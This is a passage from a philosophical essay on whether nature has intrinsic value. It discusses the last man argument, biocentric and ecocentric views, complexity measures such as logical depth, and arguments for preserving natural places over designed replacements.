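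2. The last man harms no other people, because there are none, and he causes the animals no suffering. He doesn't harm himself either.
3. So if the principle is true, he may kill everything.
4. But killing everything would be wrong.
5. So the principle is false.

Lamb points out that intrinsic value appears in neither this argument nor Routley's 1973 paper. To reach a conclusion about value, we have to add that the act is wrong because living things are valuable for their own sake. Routley tentatively suggested a different repair, forbidding acts that *would* harm other people if they were there. He didn't think this was adequate, but it shows that someone can condemn the last man and still care only about people.

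Harm to the animals could also explain why the destruction seems wrong. Even a painless death deprives an animal of any pleasure it would have had, so a hedonist can object to the killing if the animals' lives were good. Don Mannison, a critic of Routley's, described a version in which the last person destroys a forest moments before dying. The forest must contain only plants for this version to rule out the hedonist's explanation.

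Another possibility is that we are judging the man's character, since he seems to destroy things just for the hell of it. Routley therefore imagined a large group of last people, whom radiation has made infertile. They humanely exterminate the wild animals and replace the forests with quarries and plantations. They may do this to meet reasonable needs, or to keep busy so that they don't brood on their extinction. Routley thought they would still be acting badly. (The philosopher J. Baird Callicott later retold the story with the last people acting out of bitterness, which brings the bad motive back.)

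Because the last people gain something from clearing the forests, anyone who condemns them must think that the forests outweigh at least some human benefits. This claim is stronger and less obvious than Moore's. We could instead remove the destroyer. Suppose an asteroid sterilises a planet of plants long after the last person has died. People who still think this is a loss can't be reacting to anyone's vice. If someone condemns the last man but is indifferent to the asteroid, they were probably judging his character rather than the loss of the plants.

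A desire theorist has a further explanation, which the philosopher Robert Elliot raised in 1978. If Routley wanted mountain ash trees to be standing in 2078, their survival would fulfil his desire even if he never knew. The last man could therefore frustrate the desires of the dead. But this explanation doesn't apply to a forest that nobody ever cared about. Routley had already complained that the survival of the blue whale shouldn't depend on what people happen to see on television.

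Mannison asked what Routley could say to someone who didn't share his reaction. A survey would show how many people agreed with Routley, but not whether they were right. This objection applies to most thought experiments in ethics, including those against hedonism, but it is more serious here because the reaction seems to weaken as we remove the animals, the vandal and the dead from the example.

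### Organisms, ecosystems and variety

Anyone who still condemns the last man has to say what valuable thing he destroyed. *Nonhuman Value* (Owe, Baum and Coeckelbergh, 2022) reviews several answers, which people often conflate.

Biocentrists hold that each living thing counts morally. The philosopher Paul Taylor argued that every organism tends to preserve itself and pursues its own good in its own way. A tree grows towards the light and withers without water, so we can harm it even if it feels nothing. Taylor concluded that all living things have equal intrinsic value and that we should not interfere with wild ones. Critics reply that nobody could live by this, because staying alive means exploiting other organisms. They also object that, on Taylor's view, the last plant of a species matters no more than one of millions.

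Ecocentrists hold that species and ecosystems matter morally as wholes. Aldo Leopold, an American forester, proposed in 1949 that we should judge an act by whether it helps to keep the biotic community whole, stable and beautiful. By this community he meant the land and everything that lives on it. Callicott regards concern for this community as the next step in a long expansion of morality. Holmes Rolston argues that a species is a unique and irreplaceable form of life. He also thinks that species have something like interests, because individuals sacrifice themselves to reproduce their kind. This second argument seems weak, since biologists can explain the sacrifice by the spread of genes, without supposing that a species strives for anything.

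Other people value the variety of life in itself. Every UN member state except the United States has ratified the Convention on Biological Diversity, whose preamble refers to the "intrinsic value of biological diversity". This view includes the variety of mosses and fungi, which MacAskill's view excludes because it counts only variety among experiences.

Three changes to a planet that contains only plants show how these positions differ:

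| Change | Each living thing counts equally | Species and ecosystems count | Variety of life counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tree in a vast forest dies | A loss | No loss if the forest carries on | No loss |
| The last hundred plants of one species die, and a hundred common plants grow instead | No overall loss, if new plants can make up for old ones | A loss | A loss |
| Machines move every plant into greenhouses, where all of them survive | No loss of life, though Taylor would object to the interference | A loss, because the ecosystem is gone | No loss |

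The last man destroys the individual plants, their species and the variety, so people can condemn him whichever of the three they think has value.

### Valued by people, or valuable without them

Hyde (2018), in *Is There a Need for Intrinsic Values in Conservation Biology?*, distinguishes what people value from what is valuable *for* people. The cassowary, a large flightless bird, benefits us by attracting tourists and helping forests regenerate. But we might also care about it for its own sake, even if it brought us no benefit. Its value could then come from human attitudes without depending on human benefit.

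Many people seem to value nature for its own sake. Owe and colleagues report two surveys from 2015, in which 82% of adults in Ohio and 81% of adults in the United States believed that wildlife has intrinsic value. In a 2018 Swedish study, only 4% of adults gave animal welfare no intrinsic value, while 49.3% valued it as much as human welfare.

However, these results are little evidence about the value of a forest without animals. Wildlife includes creatures that can enjoy themselves and suffer, so a hedonist could agree that many wild animals' lives matter for their own sake. The Swedish result concerns animal welfare directly. And someone who believes that wildlife has intrinsic value may or may not think it would have this value if nobody had ever cared about it.

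Philosophers disagree about that last point. Elliot described a subjectivist view on which a thing has value only if somebody values it at some time. The valuer and the thing need not exist at the same time, so a forest could still be valuable after the last man's death because people once valued it. Lamb argues that a subjectivist needs this version to object to the last man. If a landscape had value only while someone was valuing it, a living one and a ruined one would be equally worthless once he died.

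Hyde suggests a less subjective possibility by comparing value with colour. A tomato in a dark cupboard is still red, because it would look red to a normal observer in normal light. A forest might similarly be valuable if suitably informed observers would value it, whether or not any exist. But it is hard to say who counts as suitably informed. Well-informed people disagree about the value of forests more than people with normal eyesight disagree about the colour of tomatoes, and we would already need to know a forest's value to judge which of them sees it correctly.

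On a fully objective view, the forest's value doesn't depend on anyone's reactions, actual or possible. This view protects nature's value most firmly against changes in human taste, but it leaves unclear how we could find out what is valuable, since we have no sense organ for value.

The three views have different implications for a universe where no valuer ever exists. On Elliot's version of subjectivism, nothing there could have value, however beautiful or alive. On the colour-like and objective views, Moore's beautiful world could still be better than the ugly one.

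### The dispute over the Conguillío Statement

Ecologists often claim that ecosystems have intrinsic value without saying which of these views they hold. *The Conguillío Statement on the values and responsibilities of ecologists*, by Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues, is an example from a February 2024 workshop in Chile. It calls on ecologists to "consider the intrinsic value of natural ecosystems", which it says need space and resources to thrive. The original statement had 33 authors, mostly ecologists but including a philosopher. It gives no argument that ecosystems have this value.

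In *No, ecosystems do not have intrinsic value!*, the ecologist Newman (2025) objected that the claim that ecosystems have intrinsic value was far more controversial than the group seemed to realise. The revised paper is more cautious. In *Intrinsic Value and Its Commitments*, Newman accepts that ecosystems have intrinsic value if this means only that some people value them for their own sake. But then destroying an ecosystem wrongs those people, not the ecosystem, much as burning a painting wrongs those who love it. A duty that binds everyone, including people who don't care about ecosystems, would need a stronger, objective kind of value.

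Newman doubts that ecosystems have that kind of value because they have no consciousness, interests or unified welfare. We can call a lake healthy if it stays stable and recovers from shocks, but this describes how well it functions. When fertiliser turns a clear lake green, the change is good for the algae and bad for the trout, but the lake is not a further being for whom it can be good or bad. Saying that ecosystems need resources to "thrive" blurs the distinction between functioning well and having welfare. Taylor's view of plants faces the same objection, because a tree's good may also be a matter of working properly, like a clock's.

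Defenders of nature can reply that something can be valuable without being good *for* anyone. Moore never claimed that his beautiful world was good for the mountains in it, and Routley denied that his ethic gave rights to trees. H. J. McCloskey, whom Routley and his collaborator Val Routley drew on, held that even the last person in the universe could have a duty to preserve a great painting, though not a duty *to* the painting. Newman tends to assume that if ecosystems had objective value, we would owe them something directly. An ecocentrist can reject this assumption and say that destroying a forest makes the world worse without wronging the forest.

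The reply seems to answer the objection about interests, but it leaves the ecocentrist without the usual explanation of why something matters. Newman argues that several other explanations fail. Being natural or rare doesn't by itself make a thing good. An ecosystem isn't valuable just because its parts are valuable or because it produces valuable organisms. An ecocentrist could say that the value of ecosystems has no further explanation, as hedonists say about pleasure. But hedonists claim to know that pleasure is good by feeling it, and nobody can know the value of an unseen ecosystem that way.

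Newman also asks how we should weigh ecosystems against people. A reserve might protect a rainforest for its own sake by forbidding an Indigenous community to hunt or clear land there. Even if the forest and the community both have intrinsic value, we can't tell from that alone whether to allow the hunting or clearing. In the first version of the paper, Newman thought there was no principled solution unless we gave up our existing ethics for humans. In the revised version, Newman says that valuing several things is not itself a problem, but that people who do so have to explain how much each one counts.

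Hyde had answered similar worries from earlier critics by pointing out that health services choose between patients who all matter for their own sake, and do so without an exact formula. He adds that conservationists shouldn't call nature infinitely valuable, since saving a hundred species would then be no better than saving one. The health example shows that we can compare things with intrinsic value. But it gives little guidance about the rainforest, because a forest and a community have much less in common than two patients, who usually need the same sort of help.

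The group behind the statement does not appear to have published a reply to Newman, and a later version keeps the disputed sentence. Arnillas, Stotz and colleagues (2026), in *Strengthening responsibilities to face global crises*, describe the statement as a "working document" and base it on an ethic of care. This ethic requires caregivers to recognise the needs of whoever or whatever they care for and respond to how the recipient reacts. One of their examples is a nurse caring for a patient. The approach may explain ecologists' commitment to nature better than any theory of value. But a patient can suffer if her needs go unmet, whereas we can say what a forest needs only after deciding which state of the forest is worth keeping, and that raises the question of its value again.

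### A planet with no observers

Suppose we remove the people and animals from Wild world and let plants, fungi and microbes use all 100 units of resources. None of them feels anything, and no one ever visits. Biocentrists, ecocentrists and people who value the variety of life can all say that this planet is good, and better than bare rock, though they may disagree about how good. Moore came to think that unseen beauty was worth almost nothing, while Routley rejected the assumption that human beings are always worth more than anything else.

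The green planet is worth nothing on any theory that counts only welfare, because it contains no pleasure, friendship or fulfilled desire. Its total welfare is zero. The critical-level and variable-value formulas and the Saturation View also give zero, while the average view has no lives to average. If people elsewhere want the planet to stay green, a desire theorist can count this in its favour, but the welfare would belong to those people.

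Some critical-level views, and views on which only suffering counts, rank an empty planet, which scores zero, above several of the four futures. These views rank the green planet and bare rock equally. On any theory that counts only welfare, a civilisation that stripped a moss-covered world for minerals would destroy nothing of value unless someone minded.

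## Complexity as a measure of value

Someone who thinks a green planet without observers is better than bare rock has to explain what makes it better. One answer is organised complexity, since the planet's plants, fungi and microbes differ from one another and still work together. Organised complexity might also explain the value of a symphony or a person, which would make it a rival to hedonism as well as a reason to value forests. But people measure complexity in different ways, and these measures lead to different conclusions about what a civilisation should keep or make.

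### Unity in variety

Critics since Plato have compared good works of art to living bodies. Aristotle thought that anything you could remove from a tragedy without disturbing the rest was not part of the whole. Kelly (2014), in *Value Monism, Richness, and Environmental Ethics*, follows this tradition forward to Robert Nozick, who argued in 1981 that most value consists of organic unity. For Nozick, a thing has more organic unity the more diverse its material is and the more tightly that material is unified. Hybrid theories of welfare use the phrase in a different sense.

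Kelly uses the word richness for the combination of unity and variety. A piece of music with a single note lacks variety, and random notes lack unity. Kelly first tries the formula R = U × V, where R is richness, U is unity and V is variety. The formula fails if unity is just the lack of variety. Suppose we measure a crowd's variety by the number of hair colours in it, and its unity by one divided by that number. A crowd with one colour scores 1 × 1 and a crowd with four scores ¼ × 4, so every crowd is equally rich.

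Kelly's solution is to look for the unity in whatever explains the variety. The numbers 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13 keep changing, but a single rule, adding the previous two, generates them. In James Joyce's *A Portrait of the Artist as a Young Man*, the language develops from a small child's to that of a clever, rebellious young man, and readers accept the changes because they sense that the language matures with the hero. On this account, a thing is rich when a simple, law-like explanation covers a lot of variety. The explanation need not describe how the thing actually came about. Kelly thinks the *Mona Lisa* would be just as rich if it had popped into existence by chance.

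Kelly also claims that richness is the only thing with intrinsic value. Kelly argues that we can compare love with knowledge, and that things are usually comparable because they share a property, as a hand and a day in Miami share heat. Someone who thinks there are several basic goods, and that one is worth twice as much as another, cannot explain that ratio. Physicists had a similar problem with electricity and magnetism, and kept looking until they found that the two were one force.

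This is a good reason to look for a common property, but it doesn't show that there is one. Richness also has an unexplained ratio between unity and variety. Kelly multiplies the two, but gives no reason not to square variety first. The choice could decide whether a tightly organised bacterium is richer than a loosely organised forest.

### Why a human outranks a mouse

The philosopher Gregory Mikkelson is even more confident, comparing Kelly's work with that of Copernicus and Darwin in *Richness Theory* (2014). He holds that everything has some intrinsic value, in proportion to how varied and harmonious it is internally, so nobody needs to draw a line between things that matter and things that don't.

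He thinks richness can reconcile judgements that seem to conflict. The Rotman Institute's report of a talk he gave in 2013 lists four: humans have more intrinsic value than members of other species, more or less; an Earth with many species is better than one without; nonhuman life as a whole is worth more than human life as a whole; and the best Earth would have many species and a moderate human economy.

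Theories that value each organism separately are hard to reconcile with all four. If every organism counts equally, a bacterium matters as much as a person. But if people count for far more than animals, adding three billion people could outweigh losing tens of billions of wild vertebrates.

Mikkelson applies the same measure to organisms and ecosystems. A human body organises more than two hundred types of cell into one working whole, more than most other organisms do, so a human is richer than a mouse. An ecosystem is also a whole, and its richness depends on the variety within it. An extra human is as rich as the first, but adds less to the Earth's richness when billions of others already exist. An extinction removes a form of life altogether, which Mikkelson thinks reduces harmony as well as variety. So a person can be more valuable than a mouse even though the last mice of a species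 add more to the Earth than the same number of extra people would.

In the talk, Mikkelson measured the richness of an organism by the size of its brain relative to its body. Several listeners thought this favoured humans by choosing a trait we have a lot of, and he admitted that it wasn't ideal. Kelly regards the match between how complex species are and how highly we value them as powerful evidence for the theory. But the ranking from worm to mouse to human also fits theories that base value on experience, because animals with more complicated brains can probably feel and do more. Complexity and feeling usually occur together in nature, but a designer could separate them by building an enormous computer that feels nothing and a very simple mind that suffers.

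One questioner asked about a runaway trolley that will kill the last beetle on Earth unless someone diverts it towards a human being. Mikkelson replied that a theory of value doesn't directly imply what anyone should do, and also that one could accept that the beetle should be saved. The first reply allows us to refuse to kill the person, but leaves the more basic worry that the world might be better if the beetle survived and the person died.

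### The length and running time of a program

Computer science offers more exact measures. We first describe an object as a string of digits. The string's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that prints exactly that string and then stops. This length depends on the programming language, but for any two languages the difference is at most a fixed amount, which hardly matters for long strings.

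This is a poor measure of organisation because random strings have the highest Kolmogorov complexity. Szabo (1994), in *Measuring Complexity*, gives the example of a hot gas. An exact description of it takes a great many bits, just as a description of a California condor's DNA does. In 1988 Charles Bennett, a physicist at IBM, published a different measure called logical depth, which is roughly the time that the shortest program takes to run. We can compare the two measures on three strings of a million digits:

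| String | Shortest program | Kolmogorov complexity | Logical depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| The digit 0, repeated | "Print 0 a million times" | Low | Low |
| Random digits | A list of all the digits, with an instruction to print it | Very high | Low |
| The first million digits of pi | A method for calculating pi, with an instruction to stop after a million digits | Low | High |

A short program for the digits of pi has to compute them, whereas the programs for the other two strings do little except print. Bennett treats the shortest program as the most plausible explanation of a string, just as scientists prefer the simplest theory that fits their data. Its running time therefore indicates how much work most plausibly went into making the string.

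The running time of the shortest program could be misleading, because a slightly longer program might run much faster. Bennett's essay *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?* (2012) gives a definition that avoids this problem. A string is *d*-deep with *s* bits of significance if every program that prints it in less than time *d* is at least *s* bits longer than it needs to be. A program that contains a million digits of pi will print them quickly, but it is millions of bits too long.

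Bennett also proved that depth grows slowly, so a fast process can't turn a shallow object into a deep one, except by a very unlikely accident. In his example, a single bacterium added to a flask of sterile nutrient soon grows into a whole culture. But nearly all the culture's depth arrived with the first cell, which carried the evidence of a long evolution.

### An ethics of depth

Vidal and Delahaye, in *Universal Ethics*, argue that organised complexity, measured by logical depth, has intrinsic value. They want an ethics that humans, machines and extraterrestrials could all use. Its three imperatives are to preserve organised complexity, to augment it, and to recursively promote whatever preserves and augments it. A composer who writes a new piece augments complexity, and recording the piece helps preserve it. Founding a music library protects many such recordings, and helping a government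 raise taxes for libraries protects them indirectly.

Gnoli (2015), in *The value added of organized information*, similarly values deep things because nobody could recreate them without repeating the whole path that led to them. This explains why rarity matters. Two copies of a book have hardly more depth than one, so throwing away a spare copy does little harm, while burning the last one may be a serious loss. The same goes for the last members of a species. Vidal and Delahaye add that destruction can be sensible when something has become easy to reconstruct. Nineteenth-century mathematicians published long tables of prime numbers, but a computer can now produce them on demand.

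How much copies count depends on how we measure total depth. A second copy adds almost nothing if we measure the universe as a single object, but it counts as much as the first if we measure each part separately and add the results. Vidal and Delahaye also mention the possible aims of maximising the depth of the shallowest part, the depth of the deepest part, or the product of all the parts' depths. They don't choose between these options, and reply that every theory faces the same question, including theories that value happiness.

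Whether we add up the parts could change the theory completely. If we do, the best future might consist of endless copies of the deepest object anyone can make, and valuing complexity would not protect us against a monoculture. The total would also depend on whether a forest counts as one part or as a million trees.

Measuring everything as one object also has the strange implication that a freezer full of DNA samples might hold much of the value of the living Earth. According to *What increases when a self-organizing system organizes itself?*, a small fragment can contain evidence of the depth of a whole system, as a single DNA molecule does for the biosphere. Vidal and Delahaye could reply that frozen samples don't produce anything new, so keeping only them would violate the second and third imperatives. But this reply makes a living forest valuable largely as a means to future complexity.

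Bennett himself has considered depth as a measure of good. In *Computation and Civilization* (2013), he raises the objection that a nuclear weapon is complex but not good. He answers that we should also count its consequences, and that Hiroshima lost an enormous amount of complexity within seconds, including private thoughts and relationships that nobody could reconstruct.

Bennett then asks whether many happy people are like many copies of a good book, which together are worth scarcely more than one. He answers that people's experiences hardly overlap, so each death destroys something unique. When someone in the audience asked why this doesn't apply to every tree that a beaver kills, Bennett said that individuality of experience fades somewhere between humans and bacteria. This seems right, but it relies on experience to decide which individuals matter, so depth alone may not be enough to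 measure value. His answer also doesn't show that 10,000 happy copies of one digital mind would be worth much more than one. Bennett doubts that an ethics based on mathematics will appeal to many people.

Another problem is that Vidal and Delahaye's measure, applied strictly, seems to give a genius more value than an average person. They recommend equal rights anyway, because equality suits democracy and helps society work well. They think democracies are better than totalitarian societies at preserving and creating complexity, and they may well be right, but they also say we should prefer totalitarian societies if those turned out to be better at it. Many people would want equal rights even if totalitarian societies did preserve and create more complexity.

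### Forests and blockchains

Nobody can calculate the depth of a forest. We would first have to decide how finely to describe it, and whether its history begins with the first trees or with the origin of life. Even with a perfect description, no general method could find the shortest program that produces it. We would need to know which of the shorter candidates eventually stop running, and Alan Turing proved that no procedure can determine this for every program. With a vast amount of computation, we could prove that an object is deep, but no amount would let us prove that one is shallow. A civilisation that wanted to clear a planet could therefore never prove that it was destroying nothing deep.

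Vidal and Delahaye reply that Kolmogorov complexity has the same problem, yet people use approximations of it to filter spam. They hope that similar tools will work for depth. But we can test a spam filter by reading the messages it blocks, whereas we would have no independent way to check a program that ranked a rainforest above a city. Hedonists can hardly object, though, since nobody knows how to measure the pleasure of an unfamiliar mind either.

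Measuring value by logical depth also raises a question about what would count as valuable. Vidal and Delahaye accept that Bitcoin's blockchain, the shared record of its transactions, has great logical depth. Each block includes a number that computers can find only by a huge amount of trial and error, although anyone can check it quickly. A program that reproduced the record could be shorter by leaving out most of the information in these numbers, but it would then have to repeat the search.

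Vidal and Delahaye present this as a practical example of the link between depth and intrinsic value, but it looks more like a counterexample. The search makes the record hard to forge, which is useful while people trade bitcoins. If everyone abandoned the currency and forgot about it, the file would be just as deep, but it is hard to believe that anyone would have a reason to preserve it for its own sake. Depth measures how much work an object required, not whether the work was worth doing. When they discuss science, Vidal and Delahaye specify "well-formed and well-informed effort". This excludes pointless work by adding a standard that isn't part of logical depth.

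### Whether all diversity counts

*On the Intrinsic Value of Diversity* (Baum and Owe, 2024), a paper for the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, examines whether any diversity is good, even without organisation. It starts by defining diversity by the number of categories, how evenly things are spread among them, and how different the categories are.

To test whether diversity has intrinsic value, they imagine that the universe is about to disappear except for the contents of one space capsule. They would rather put in a cup, a ball and a shoe than three cups. This preference might only reflect respect for the last remains of human civilisation, so they replace the objects with a "blargh", a "criftula" and a "dombit", about which we know nothing except that they differ. They still hope for one of each, even if the selection is random.

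Preferring the mixed capsule doesn't require giving up anything else of value, so the test has the same weakness as Moore's two worlds. Baum and Owe recognise that they also need to weigh diversity against other values, so they imagine a genie who will rearrange the entire cosmos. One of them would use diversity only to break ties, while the other would give up a little of another value, such as well-being, for more diversity.

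They also lean towards thinking that more diversity is always better, other things being equal, but they don't simply want as many categories as possible. Given 100 objects, they would choose 80 to 90 types over 100, because having several of some types and one of others makes a more complex pattern. This preference brings back some of the concern with structure that richness theorists started from.

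Illness is a problem for anyone who values all diversity, because a healthy population becomes more diverse if some people fall ill. Baum and Owe reply that this is a diversity of *amounts* of health, whereas people who value diversity usually care about different types of thing. But diseases also come in different types, and eradicating smallpox removed one kind of virus from the wild. A defender of diversity can say that saving people from smallpox mattered incomparably more, but must still count the disappearance of the virus as a small loss.

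Baum and Owe find it harder to judge a capsule that must contain three people in excruciating pain. They tentatively prefer that all three suffer the same type of pain rather than different types. If they are right, diversity is good among good or neutral things but may be bad among bad ones. We would then need another theory to determine which things are bad.

### Intricate suffering

Richness theory doesn't treat pain as bad in itself. In the doctoral dissertation *A Theory of the Good* (2003), Kelly argues that pleasure and pain are neither good nor bad in themselves. Kelly thinks a certain kind of happiness is valuable, but only because it is rich. Mikkelson's theory draws on this work, and he thinks it has superseded the view that only feeling beings have intrinsic value.

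Vidal and Delahaye also try to explain the value of happiness in terms of complexity. Pleasure and pain evolved to keep organisms alive, and so to preserve their complexity. Stress makes animals less able to reproduce, while happy people tend to develop their abilities and relationships. On this view, hurting someone is bad because it damages the person's structure or makes them less effective.

Measuring value by complexity gives sensible answers about most of the pain we know. Someone in agony can't study or enjoy company, so torture makes a life less rich as well as less pleasant. But this link between pain and lost richness depends on how humans and other animals happen to work. An intricate digital mind might suffer constantly and still compose magnificent symphonies, while another composes equally good ones and loves doing so. If the two are equally complex, they are equally valuable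 by both richness and depth. If misery were structured slightly more intricately than joy, these measures would favor building the suffering mind.

A defender could accept this, as a committed hedonist accepts that a long enough life as an oyster is better than Haydn's. A more plausible view is that complexity is one good among several and that pain is bad in itself. We would then have to weigh complexity against pain without an explanation of how much of one offsets the other, which Kelly hoped to avoid. That seems a smaller drawback than being indifferent between the two composers.

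### Complexity in the four futures

If we measure the complexity of each future as a whole, Uniform bliss and Vast and modest do badly, because each contains thousands of copies of one kind of being. Vast and modest could still rank above Uniform bliss if its beings had more complex minds, because pleasure no longer counts in itself. If we instead add up the complexity of each being, every copy counts in full, and either of these futures could rank first of the three.

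Rich lives contains a thousand different people with their friendships, discoveries and works of art. Wild world has far fewer people but a thousand species that live together. Mikkelson would probably prefer Wild world, which resembles his ideal of an Earth with many species and a moderate human economy. The ethics of depth gives a less definite answer, because Vidal and Delahaye don't say how to weigh preserving against augmenting. Wild world preserves more of what evolution has produced, while Rich lives, with more people, would probably produce more new science and art.

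Wild world may also contain the most diversity, but on Baum and Owe's view this would add little value. Someone who agreed with them and otherwise valued only total pleasure would still choose Uniform bliss.

The animals' pleasure, *w*, has no direct effect on how rich or deep Wild world is. A forest of miserable animals would be as valuable as one of contented animals if both forests were equally varied and worked equally well.

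## Preserving what exists or building something richer

Measuring value by complexity favours rainforests over gravel, but it doesn't obviously favour keeping the rainforests. An advanced civilisation might build something far more intricate on the same land, whether we measure by richness or by logical depth. Defenders of nature then face a dilemma:

1. If a rainforest is valuable because it is complex, and engineers can build something more complex in its place, they should replace it.
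2. If it is valuable because it arose naturally, its complexity doesn't matter. A gravel plain arose naturally too, so it should be just as valuable.

Hardly anyone who wants to save rainforests believes either conclusion. They can avoid both by valuing *natural complexity*, which a thing has only if it is complex and arose without design. A rainforest is then worth more than a gravel plain because it is more complex, and worth more than an equally complex designed substitute because it arose naturally.

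We still need to know how much origin counts. Suppose a rainforest has a complexity of 100, and natural origin doubles the value of whatever has it. The rainforest is then worth 200, which is more than a designed system with a complexity of 150 but much less than one with a complexity of 1,000. If engineers keep building more complex systems, those systems will eventually be worth more than the rainforest, however large the fixed bonus for natural origin. Someone who thinks the engineers should still spare the rainforest needs a reason to preserve it even when something more valuable could replace it.

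### Forged paintings and restored dunes

Suppose a mining company wants to dig up coastal dunes for rutile, a titanium ore, and promises to restore them exactly. Robert Elliot, in *Faking Nature* (1982), argues that something of value would be lost even if the company kept its promise. He compares the restored dunes to a forgery. If someone promised you a Vermeer and gave you a perfect replica of one that no longer existed, you would be disappointed because Vermeer didn't paint it, even if nobody could see any difference. The original dunes likewise have a history that people did not direct, and no restoration can reproduce it.

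Elliot accepts that some natural things, such as diseases, aren't good, and that turning a barren, ecologically ruined landscape into something richer may be an improvement. He objects to replacing a rich natural place with a rich artificial one, so his view depends on both complexity and origin. He calls this an extra reason for preservation, but "by no means decisive".

One objection is that a forest's origin matters only to people who know about it. If engineers secretly restored a forest overnight, walkers would enjoy it just as much. Elliot replies that a thief who swaps your Vermeer for a perfect copy has taken something from you, even if you never find out. He also imagines John, who loves wilderness and wrongly believes he is in one. John might be in an experience machine, a forest of plastic trees, or a real forest restored after strip mining. Elliot thinks the real trees are far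 better than the plastic ones, but that John is deprived of something he values in all three cases.

These examples show that people can lose something they care about without noticing. They don't show that an untouched forest is better in itself, because a desire theorist can explain John's loss by his unfulfilled desire for one. We can exclude such desires by imagining two identical forests that nobody will ever visit or think about, one that evolved and one that machines assembled last week. Elliot's view favours the first, but the comparison with the Vermeer supports it much less when nobody is hoping for the real thing.

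Peter Losin, in a 1986 review also titled *Faking Nature*, objects that forgers deceive people and restorers don't. He suggests the restoration of the Sistine Chapel ceiling as a better comparison. But Elliot's argument doesn't depend on deception. In another of Elliot's examples, a council engineer openly offers to replace a fragile garden sculpture with a perfect copy, and the owner still has a reason to refuse. The Sistine Chapel comparison fits cleaning a polluted river, where most of the original survives, but not rebuilding the dunes after a mining company has destroyed them. Light (1998), in *Restoration of Art and Restoration of Nature*, also rejects the forgery analogy, and thinks we should judge "malicious" restoration separately from other kinds. This seems right, since promising to restore a place in order to get permission to destroy it is very different from repairing damage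 that someone else did.

Losin also points out that people can value natural places more than restored ones without being right to do so. This is the more serious objection, because Elliot mostly describes what people value. Losin's other complaint is that Elliot defines "natural" as unmodified by human activity, as if humans weren't part of nature. Defenders of nature can accept that humans are part of nature and still care whether anyone designed a place.

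### Cohen's bias towards existing things

In *Rescuing conservatism*, the philosopher G. A. Cohen (2011) defends "a bias in favour of retaining what is of value", even when we could replace it with something more valuable. His argument applies to colleges and statues as well as forests. He thinks that if you happily destroy a fine statue to make a slightly better one, you treat the first as a mere container for beauty. In his view, you should care about the statue itself, and not only about how much beauty there is.

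Cohen adds that we may value a thing because of its special relation to us, and that we must accept some things as given. Quigley (2024) reports in *Conservatism and Justified Attachment* that Cohen found the attitude of "universal mastery over everything" repugnant and, at the limit, insane. A civilisation that treated every forest and custom as raw material for something better would have that attitude.

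Cohen's reason can apply even if the replacement would be better, but it may not be strong. Joe Carlsmith's *On green* (2024) notes that Cohen deliberately avoids saying how much weight it should get. A small bias toward what exists would protect the rainforest from a slightly better substitute but not from one ten times as good. A bias large enough to save the rainforest from that substitute might also require us to keep a decent hospital when we could build one ten times as good on the same site. If we say the bias is stronger for forests than for hospitals, we have to explain why, and natural origin is an obvious candidate.

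Philosophers also disagree about whether Cohen's examples support his view. *Value Conservatism and its Challenge to Consequentialism* (2021) explains that someone who always wants the most valuable outcome can account for many of the examples by treating historical significance as valuable for its own sake. An old college has a history that a new one lacks, so the new one may not be better. Cohen's reason for preserving things then becomes another way in which a thing's origin adds to its value, and a good enough replacement can outweigh that added value.

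In *Conservatism Reconsidered*, O'Brien (2022) agrees that Cohen's own examples don't favour his thesis over standard views, but offers a case that might. In one history, a valuable thing has always existed and then perishes. In the other, it comes into existence at that moment and lasts forever. It exists for an unlimited time in both histories, but only the first contains a loss. Anyone who prefers the second history for this reason seems to share Cohen's attitude. Quigley doubts this preference explains much, since Cohen thought every sane person has some conservative bias, and indifference between the two histories doesn't seem insane.

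Quigley bases conservatism on attachment instead. We become attached to the things that make up our lives, it hurts to lose them, and someone who is always looking for an upgrade will find it hard to be content. This explains why nobody should keep looking for a slightly better husband, but it gives us little reason to spare a forest that no one knows about.

People can also become attached to the wrong object. Westeren (2025), in *Preserving value in the face of climate change*, describes mistaking some tree stumps by the Thames for the remains of the poplars whose felling Gerard Manley Hopkins mourned in a poem. People had replanted Hopkins's poplars twice, further upstream. By the time Westeren learned this, years of walks had made the stumps matter to him. People might similarly come to love whatever replaced a rainforest, but that wouldn't show that nothing had been lost.

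A further problem is that Cohen's bias protects a replacement once it exists. Nebel (2021), in *Conservatisms about the Valuable*, imagines that we have a fake version of Aristotle's lost second book of the *Poetics* and could get the real one back by destroying the fake. Cohen's bias favours keeping the fake, because it exists and the original doesn't. Similarly, if engineers had replaced a rainforest last year, the bias would favour keeping their creation over restoring the rainforest. Quigley reports that Cohen accepted this implication but regarded it as a shortcoming.

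### A forest that changes by itself

It is also unclear what preserving a forest would involve. Forests burn and regrow, and they lose some species and gain others. If Cohen's bias applied to a forest's present state, rangers would have to manage the forest like a garden, putting out every fire and keeping out every new species.

Cohen allows that some things, such as bonfires, are changeable by nature. Nebel says the same about sandcastles, which we have no reason to preserve forever. Nebel proposes that we should preserve things worth caring about for their own sake when preservation is good *for them*. He thinks a bulldozer is bad for an ecosystem, but Newman would reply that an ecosystem has no welfare to reduce.

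Elliot's emphasis on history is more helpful. He thinks wilderness matters because of its causal continuity with the past, which an ordinary forest fire doesn't break. He also denies that drawing a boundary around a wilderness turns it into an artefact, because preventing damage is different from repairing it.

This distinction becomes less clear when the threat is natural. One of Elliot's examples is protecting the Great Barrier Reef from the crown-of-thorns starfish, which eats coral. Divers who remove the starfish save the reef by interfering with a natural process. The same problem will eventually affect the whole planet, because the Sun is slowly getting brighter and will probably make Earth too hot for forests in about a billion years. A civilisation could shade the planet, which would make its forests depend on human engineering, or leave nature alone and lose them. Shading seems the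 better choice for anyone who values natural complexity, since it keeps the complexity and most of the history, but someone who wants only to leave nature alone would have to reject it.

### Respect for what nobody made

Carlsmith looks for the reason in an attitude he calls "green", after one of the five colours in the card game *Magic: The Gathering*. He associates it with nature, tradition and an unwillingness to control everything. His main example is someone who casually cuts down a giant, ancient redwood for lumber.

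He thinks this is wrong in some way but finds it hard to say how. The forest might yield a new vaccine, other people might love the tree, and animals might depend on it, but he isn't thinking of any of this when he looks up at a redwood. He also doesn't think the tree is conscious, and saying it has rights feels strained to him. He concludes that the logger lacks something like respect.

Our ignorance is another reason to leave forests alone, because ecosystems are complicated and people who try to improve them often do harm. That reason should weaken as a civilisation learns more, but Carlsmith suspects that the need for respect would not, and that very powerful people might need respect most.

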